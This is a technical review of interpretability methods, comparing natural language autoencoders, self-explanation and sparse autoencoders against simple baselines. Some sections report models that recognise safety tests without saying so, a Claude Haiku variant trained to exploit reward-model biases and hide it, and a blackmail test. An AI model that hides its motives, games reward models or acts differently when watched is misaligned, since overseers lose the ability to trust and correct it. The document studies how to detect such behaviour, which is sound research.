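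Editing the meaning of an explanation is a better test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the explanation of an activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. This increased the frequency of odd numbers more than adding a random vector did. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the ordinary meanings of these two words. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Opus.

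### False claims and missing details

Readers can check some of an explanation's claims against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for Opus explanations. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training while the FVE rose.

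The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur at several tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true. The reconstructor also helps a little, because deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. However, the difference is too noisy to judge individual claims.

In *WorkspaceBench* (2026), Blank and colleagues examined the intermediate steps a model takes to reach an answer. For example, a model that gives "Fe" as the symbol of the element with atomic number 26 should first represent "iron". According to Denamganaï, NLAs named many such steps, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the context contradicted. A language model given only the prompt was a strong baseline, because the researchers had chosen many of the steps by working them out from the prompt.

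Explanations also leave out information that a simple classifier can find. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method and tested it on Qwen3-8B. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But on all six classification tasks, linear probes on the activations beat a language model that read the descriptions. On the sentiment of film reviews, the probe scored 88.5% and the language model 72.5%, so with guessing at 50% the probe's baseline share is 1.7. The comparison favours the probes, which had labelled examples for each task.

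In the arithmetic test for activation oracles, the target may not have computed the answer yet. Chalnev's test addresses this by using a probe to check what the activation contains. On problems with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions gave the right number, and most gave a common one such as 5, 10 or 12. The probe, at the same position, identified the first digit every time, so that digit was in the activation, but only about half of the descriptions included it.

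### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and a model may have it without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the model as aware in that transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a coding benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in ordinary chats. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

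Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. They added a direction for "being tested" to the activations, and measured awareness rose in all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude make the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

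The realism edits cannot separate the model's suspicion from the appearance of the text, because a person who read the prompts would also find fewer signs of a test in the realistic versions. Some explanations mention the format of SWE-bench, which another language model might recognise from the transcript. The missing baseline is a text-only judge that reads each transcript and decides whether it looks like a test.

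Steering is stronger evidence that the verbalizer reads the activations. But an added vector may be unusually easy to detect, as with the "pirate" direction in the oracle experiments.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness of the test less often than Opus said it suspected one. The fifty sampled tokens are a small part of a response of thousands, but even explanations right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

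### The auditing game

In an auditing game, an agent investigates a model that researchers have given a hidden motive. The target here was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias is to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Haiku learned to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The agent had to find the motive behind this behaviour.

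Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had helped agents in an earlier version of the game when the SAEs' training data included the invented documents, but agents using SAEs trained on other data failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may work as a complicated "semantic search" over training data, which an ordinary search tool could do as well. An agent would look up a suspicious behaviour and find a feature whose example texts lead it to the incriminating documents.

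To avoid this problem, the researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the documents. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could always talk to the target. Depending on the condition, it also had the NLA, the SAE, or a tool for searching some or all of the target's training data.

Anthropic reports that agents that had the NLA but no access to training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With a floor of 0, the baseline share is below 0.25, so the NLA has one of the clearest leads of any explainer so far. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition.

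Agents did well when they could search only the first stage of training, which included the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no advantage. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages, and in that case the NLA helped. An NLA is therefore most useful to an auditor who lacks the relevant data or does not know where to look.

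The verbalizer could be repeating its own memory instead of reading the activation, because it started as a copy of the altered Haiku and so had also learned about the Oxford study. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku would test this. If it still mentioned biased reward models, the information did not come from the activation. An auditor might not mind, since the verbalizer reveals the motive either way, but the result would then be little evidence of how well NLAs read activations.

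### One true account among close rivals

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader tell true statements from false ones. The test used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on 96 and 93 real conversations, respectively. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements about things such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each statement by changing one or two claims. In one case, it changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

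A language-model judge read either the transcript or the NLA's explanation and chose which account followed from it. The score is the share of other accounts that the judge ranked below the true one, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The real floor is higher, because the rivals are edited copies and sometimes read like it. Denamganaï measured this *shuffled-evidence floor* by giving the judge the same accounts with evidence from a different conversation. The gain is the part of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

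gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Judge's evidence, Qwen | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| Explanation | Original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Explanation | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

The explanations gave a gain of about 25% on Gemma. If we use these gains as the scores above the floor, the transcript's baseline share is about 8 on Qwen and 4 on Gemma.

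The explanations were much more useful for identifying the conversation. When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, the judge's gain from Qwen's explanations was 73%. The explanations convey what a conversation is about, but few of the details that separate a true account from a close rival.

The transcript has two advantages in this comparison. First, the explanation describes a single activation near the end of the conversation, and that activation may not hold all the details. A general-purpose probe on the same activation gained only 17% with the original wording, and its 5% gain with paraphrases was not statistically significant. Second, the filter kept only rivals that a judge with the transcript had rejected. Still, a much smaller language model that had no part in the filtering gained 63% from the transcript, so the details were not hard to find in it.

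### Whether a hint caused the answer

Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint caused an answer, which the transcript alone cannot show. The target models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after a hint such as a professor's opinion. In some prompts the hint made the model switch answers, while in others it pointed to the answer the model had already given without a hint. The two kinds of transcript look alike, and the judge did not see the run without the hint, which is needed to tell them apart.

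This test has its own trivial baseline, a rule that attributes the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong. The rule gains 57% on Qwen without any information about the model, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the model's own answers were usually right. Denamganaï therefore scored the judges separately on cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, where the rule gains nothing.

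On those cases, no method that read the explanations gained more than 8%, and the language-model judge gained nothing from Qwen's. The judge gained about 17% from Qwen's transcripts, perhaps by guessing which hints would be persuasive, but only 4% from Gemma's. None of the 1,095 explanations for the two models mentioned a hint.

The activations contained the information, since linear probes separated the two kinds across all the prompts with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 on Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on exactly this question, and Denamganaï chose the position, just before the answer letter, because the Qwen probe did best there. Explanations at other positions may mention the hint, but that would not show that the hint changed the answer.

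### Secrets that are not in the text

An activation can also contain information that fine-tuning added and that appears in no transcript. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on twelve fine-tuned models, three for each of four base models. Each fine-tuned model had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The NLAs were trained only on the original base models.

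The explanations named the secret word, which never appeared in the prompts, at 14% to 27% of positions. A text reader might guess the word from the model's hints, so the researchers also checked the prompt tokens alone, which were identical for the three models with the same base. On those tokens, the explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at 2.8% at most.

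The other models' words serve as a null control, and the gap rules out text inversion, since the same text led to three different answers. The verbalizer's own memory cannot explain the gap either, because the verbalizer never learned the secrets. The result is therefore cleaner evidence than the auditing game that the verbalizer reads activations. But it is an easy case, because the secret is one common word and the fine-tuning trained the model to do little except hint at it. A list of the words that an activation makes most probable would be a useful baseline here and would take little compute.

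Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. They recovered the secret word for most of the tested models, and the most informative tokens came before the user's message. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the natural language autoencoder beat a baseline that uses only the models' outputs, but not the best existing methods for comparing two models.

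They also tested word analogies such as king − man + woman, by subtracting one word's activation from another's and adding a third. The explanation of the result named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time. No text produced these combined vectors, so there was no text to recover. But such analogies come from research on word vectors, where the standard method is to return the word with the nearest vector. Using this nearest-neighbour method as a baseline would show whether a verbalizer is needed to pass the test.

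A simple baseline also does well at choosing which activations to explain. Explaining every token takes a lot of compute, so Torrielli and colleagues tried to predict which positions would yield an explanation relevant to an audit. They tested 13 signals from inside the model, alone and in pairs, against a small classifier whose only input is where a token is in the chat, such as in the user's message or the reply. In the ten combinations of model and dataset where relevant explanations were rare, they selected eight positions per transcript. The classifier's choices led to a relevant explanation 49% of the time, compared with 39% for the best signal pairs and 19% for random choice, which gives a baseline share of 1.5.

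## Models that explain their own behaviour, against other models and simple predictors

Researchers can train a model to answer questions about itself instead of building a separate reader for its activations. A high score on these questions does not by itself show that the model has privileged access to its own workings, because much of its behaviour is easy to predict from outside. For example, anyone can guess what a model will answer when asked for the capital of France.

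The right baseline is therefore a different model trained on the same examples of the target's behaviour. It can be a sign of privileged access only if the target outperforms this baseline. The target does so in several experiments, but a model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, and there is little evidence that the target's advantage comes from anything beyond this similarity.

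### Swapped activations and removed hints

Li and colleagues, who trained explainers on feature labels, also trained them on two tasks about behaviour. The main target was Qwen3-8B, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, also learned to explain it. Only the explainers were trained, while the target's weights stayed fixed.

The first task uses *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations with activations from a different input. The target model's prompt contains "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace the model's activations at one token, in one block of layers, with activations from its run on "Rome is the capital of". The answer may stay "France" or change, for example to "Italy". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what, from the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and the average of the inserted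 activations.

In the second task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to which letter. An exact match requires both parts to be right.

| Target | Explainer | Swapped activations, exact match | Removed hint, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
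| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Each model explains its own behaviour better than the other model explains it. With a floor of 0, the other model's baseline share on Qwen is 0.85 for swapped activations and 0.70 for removed hints.

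Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although its answer changed in 67% of the test set. Rarely predicting a change inflates *content match*, which checks only the predicted answer, when most answers stay the same. Untrained Qwen scored 35.3 on it overall, with 96.4% on unchanged cases and 10.3% on the rest. It would have scored about 88% if nine tenths of the test cases had been unchanged. Li and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages the F1 for "changed" and "unchanged", so a model that always predicts the same one scores below 50. Untrained Qwen scored 44.4 on macro F1, the trained Llama 70.5 and the trained Qwen 87.0.

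### What the explainers relied on

Li and colleagues retrained the Qwen explainer with one input missing each time to find out which inputs mattered for swapped activations. Exact match was 65.0 without the layers and 63.9 without the token, so neither was needed. Another model could work out both from the remaining inputs 98.7% of the time.

Without the inserted activation, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still 5.8 points above Llama's score with the activation. More than half of Qwen's lead on this task therefore does not depend on reading the activation.

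Some of the score comes from regularities in the data. Li and colleagues balanced the dataset because the answer always changed for some combinations of token and layer, but strong patterns remain. In the Llama test set, for example, swapping the activation at the original answer's place in the list, in the second block of layers, changed the output in 545 of 573 cases.

The published counts for Llama are detailed enough to build a lookup table that predicts, for each block of layers and type of token (subject, relation, original answer or other option), whichever outcome was more common in training. Its macro F1 is 74.1 on the 5,600 test cases in those counts. The trained Llama explainer scored 77.5 with the activation and 73.9 without it, and the Qwen explainer scored 75.1. With a floor of 50, the table's baseline share is 0.88. If the table also records which option is the right answer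 to the other prompt, a fact that only the activation could reveal, its score rises to 82.1, above both explainers. The table can't name the new answer, so it can't compete with the explainers on exact match.

The hint task has a shortcut too. The hinted letter was random, so it should have differed from Qwen's own answer about 75% of the time, and Qwen's answer changed in 67% of cases. Someone who knew Qwen's answer without the hint could predict a change whenever the hint differed from it, and would be right about 92% of the time. A copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint much as Qwen does, but Llama can do this only where the two models agree, which may explain most of the 25-point gap. Scoring both explainers only on questions that the two models answer alike without a hint would show how much of the gap remains.

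### Predicting answers to hypothetical questions

The comparison between a target and an outsider trained on its behaviour comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which studied larger models. In a typical question, the model is shown "Near the summits of Mount" and must give the second character of the completion it would write. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples from six datasets and tested the models on six others.

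Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A shortage of examples does not explain the gap, because in a separate test that varied the amount of data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

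The trivial baseline here is the most common answer to each type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time. Untrained models did about as well as this baseline, and untrained GPT-4o scored 32.6% on itself. If we take 32.6% as a rough floor, Llama's baseline share on GPT-4o is only 0.24.

In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about how it used to behave.

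Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models asked about a property of a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, could not do better than always guessing the most common answer.

It does not explain why Llama's lead over GPT-4o disappeared on a question that matters more for safety: whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Guessing scores 50%, so the baseline share for GPT-4o, the outsider, is 26.5/24.5, or 1.08.

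### Similarity without self-knowledge

A model might predict its own behaviour well only because it resembles itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models without fine-tuning them.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. Take the invented pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

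direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The prompted preference comes from asking the model which sentence is better. If models can introspect, model A's prompted preferences should track A's direct preferences more closely than they track those of a very similar model B.

Song and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of models, including each model with itself, on 294 sentence pairs where the models did not nearly all agree. The correlations never exceeded 0.25 and were higher for more similar models. They then used a regression to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of being the same model. At a given level of similarity, correlations were about 0.05 higher between unrelated models than between a model and itself, the opposite of what we would expect if models could introspect. Models that differed only in their random starting values predicted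 each other about as well as they predicted themselves. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

This is a careful null result, but it does not refute *Looking Inward*, because untrained models were poor at predicting themselves there too. Training may teach a model to use information it would not otherwise use. But *Looking Inward* did not control for similarity, so its result does not rule out the simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the intermediate view that a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this does not show the model is aware of how it processes anything.

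Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) controls for this with a predictor that returns the average behaviour of several models, without using any information from the target model. On one benchmark, self-reports became more accurate after training, but so did this average, because training had made the model's behaviour more typical. Only the improvement beyond that of the average can count as self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues checked for a similar problem by making the behaviour equally varied before and after training, and their result held. The tests by Li and colleagues avoid the problem because their target is fixed.

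### Choosing a fair outsider

Another model may also explain the target's behaviour less well than the target does for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. It may be weaker, or built so differently from the target that it has trouble using the target's activations.

Testing both directions deals with the first worry. Suppose that a score is the sum of the explainer's general skill, the ease of the target and a bonus for explaining oneself. Then, for models A and B:

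A's lead on target A = bonus + (A's skill − B's skill)

B's lead on target B = bonus + (B's skill − A's skill)

Averaging the two leads cancels the skills and leaves the bonus, which is 8.4 points for swapped activations, 16.2 for removed hints, and 14.8 for Llama and GPT-4o in *Looking Inward*. A difference in general skill cannot explain these results, as long as skill and bonus do simply add together.

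But the bonus still includes the effect of similarity, so the outsider should match the target's individual answers as closely as possible. Matching only the benchmark score would not remove this effect, since two models can both get 70% of questions right and miss different ones. A good candidate is a model with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, would be cheaper. It tied with the target at labelling features, but Li and colleagues did not try it on the two behavioural tasks.

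A tie between the target and a near-twin would mean that the explanations do not require being the target. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for this standard, under which a model introspects only if it beats another model that has the same external information. One could object that a near-twin is too strict a baseline, because it has learned almost the same abstractions as the target and could tie with it even if both rely on them heavily. Such a tie is possible, and the target would still be the most convenient explainer, since nobody has to train a twin.

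Comparing a model with its untrained copy cannot replace comparing it with a different model trained on the same examples. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The trained models did much better than the same models without this training, even on a hint task they had not been trained on. But a different model trained on the same examples might improve as much, so this gain alone is not evidence of privileged access.

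### Whether explanations help others predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful without privileged access if it helps someone else predict what the model will do. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS* to test this with yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring. They avoided questions with objectively right answers, because a predictor could get those right without learning anything about the model.

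GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the target's answers, either alone or with explanations, and then predicted the probability p that the target would answer "yes" to a new question. If the true probability is y, the error is the *KL divergence*:

error = y · ln(y / p) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 0.6 when the truth is 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09.

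| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer in training | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average of three neighbours | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, target's own explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, contrasting examples | 0.09 | 0.08 |

None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved GPT-4's performance. Logistic regression, which fits a single weighted sum to a numerical summary of each question, came close to GPT-4 even though the researchers had selected questions that were hard for this method.

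GPT-4 could use good explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 a rough but true description of it, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.30. With the formula's exact weights, it fell to 0.16. The explanations of the real models therefore probably added little to what GPT-4 could learn from the examples.

Those models are now very old, and newer ones do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models then predict its decision on a patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age.

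The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. This is the best recent evidence that models have access to information about themselves, but the explanations could also have helped more because a model is more similar to itself than to other models. For example, two models can agree about one patient but weigh age differently for the next.

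These results may differ from those of *ALMANACS* partly because the studies were designed differently. In *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 saw explanations of ten other questions, whereas the predictors here saw an explanation of a nearly identical case. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models, but the benefit depended strongly on how the researchers altered the questions.

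Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Such tests need a control without explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that predictors agreed strongly with the target when they knew only the names of the possible answers and had no examples or explanations. A predictor can do this by giving the correct answer, which matches the target's answer whenever the target is also correct. A predictor that does this may ignore a useful explanation, so if adding an explanation doesn't improve predictions, that does not prove the explanation was uninformative.

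Karvonen and colleagues made this shortcut less useful by looking for unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short code snippet in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit like this one would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or the labels of active SAE features.

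None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings overnight. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never stated whether one caused the other. The autoencoder's explanations stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

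## Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders, against random features and untrained networks

High automated interpretability scores are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found what a network learned, though researchers often use them to defend SAEs. SAEs fitted to untrained networks can score about as well, and so can SAEs whose feature directions must stay close to their random starting values. Both baselines are less random than they sound, however, so the scores may understate the difference between real and random features.

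### Why a score needs a null control

A language model asked for the common pattern in a set of texts will nearly always name one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B label features from networks with random weights. One feature was active on "Stark" in texts about Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions. Llama labelled it "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

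Scoring should detect labels like this one, and a null control can show whether it does. Comparing scores with those from an untrained network tests whether they depend on anything learned in training, which shuffling the explanations does not test.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of normal language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of four altered versions. The altered versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

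| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

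Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The baseline share of an untrained network is therefore close to 1. Detection scores showed the same pattern, as did SAEs trained on ten times as much text for two of the smaller models.

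The exceptions include the smallest models, where random networks scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also point to two earlier studies in which trained networks did clearly better, one on models of chess games and the other by Bricken and colleagues on a single-layer model.

The scores also barely changed with SAE quality. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Heap and colleagues tried a very small SAE with four active features per token instead of the usual 32. It reconstructed activations much worse than the usual SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar.

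### What the random networks' features respond to

A random network still receives ordinary text, and each token still enters it as the same vector every time. Suppose that an activation x is the sum of two feature directions, and that a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W:

x = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂

Wx = z₁·(Wd₁) + z₂·(Wd₂)

The output is again a sum of two fixed directions, with the same amounts z₁ and z₂. If d₁ represents the token "papers" in the input, Wd₁ represents it in the output, and an SAE can learn Wd₁ just as easily. Real layers are more complicated, but in toy experiments small random networks preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. The noise control destroys the structure at the input, because "papers" no longer has a fixed direction.

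If this explanation is right, the random networks' features should mostly respond to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues tested this with an entropy measure, where p is the share of a feature's activity that falls on each token:

entropy = −Σ p · ln p

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The random networks' features also tended to score worse the more tokens they covered, and only the trained networks had features that covered many different tokens and still scored well.

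Commenters in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* object that this explains away the result. They argue that single-token features are the easiest to score well on, because a language model can easily predict where "activates on this token" applies. They also quote the 2023 control by Bricken and colleagues, in which an SAE on a random one-layer network found features for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The other features activated on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make sense of most of them.

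The commenters are probably right that a trained network's features are better. But their argument confirms that the score is flawed. Features that a token lookup table could predict get high scores, so the score can't distinguish a network that has learned a lot from one that has learned nothing.

A fairer comparison would leave out the single-token features and score the rest. This should be practical beyond the first layer, because *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that the single-token ones are concentrated in the first layer.

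### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. The encoder of an SAE computes how active each feature is, and the decoder holds the feature directions. Each of their three baselines restricts one of these parts and trains the other normally:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions keep their random starting values.
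- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and training sets only the threshold for activity and the directions.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained. For *sparse probing*, they picked the feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how accurately that feature classifies new texts. For *causal editing*, they replaced feature values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

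| SAE | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These are averages over three runs with BatchTopK, a common type of SAE. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature (half of them did). Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline. With a floor of 0.5, the baseline share is 0.93.

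Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline came this close on all three measures, because each comparison uses whichever baseline did best. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

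The trained SAEs also do better in the paper's own significance tests. The paper makes 30 comparisons per measure, across three layers from two models, two types of SAE and five frozen variants. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of probing and 20 of editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of a tie. More than half of those 19 involve the soft-frozen decoder. Excluding that variant, the trained SAE was significantly better in 39 of the 48 comparisons of probing and editing.

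The causal editing score also has a high floor. An edit that does nothing scores roughly 0.5, because the metric averages a score for changing the intended fact and a score for leaving other facts alone. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B failed to learn anything and explained none of the variance, but still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on that layer and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma, so a frozen SAE scoring close to them on these layers is weak evidence that it edits facts as well as they do.

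On layer 12 of Gemma, where editing did work, the baseline shares for editing with a floor of 0.5 are 1.04 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.64 for the frozen encoder and 0.25 for the frozen decoder. The order is different for probing, where the frozen decoder has a share of 0.87, the soft-frozen decoder 0.72 and the frozen encoder 0.62.

### How random the baselines are

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 can therefore end up as

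d = 0.8 · (random start) + 0.6 · (anything training chooses)

The limit leaves training a lot of freedom. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and training can raise a direction's similarity to any chosen target from there to about 0.6 without exceeding the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a good score.

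They also tried stricter limits, which partly answers this objection. At a limit of 0.95, or about 18 degrees, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, while reconstruction fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Directions that are almost entirely random can therefore achieve most of the editing score. They did not measure interpretability in this test.

Interpretability scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their high scores show that a trained encoder can produce recognisable patterns of activity even when the decoder directions barely move. These scores don't show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the right baseline for testing that claim, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

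Sparse probing also depends only on the encoder, and here the frozen encoder came closer to the trained one, scoring 0.64 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues attribute results like this partly to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random features, a few will track almost any concept by chance, and the test uses the best one.

Even the frozen decoder in the table is not entirely random, because its directions come from a distribution fitted to the network's real activations. It explains 57% of the variance, compared with 43% when the directions are spread evenly over all orientations.

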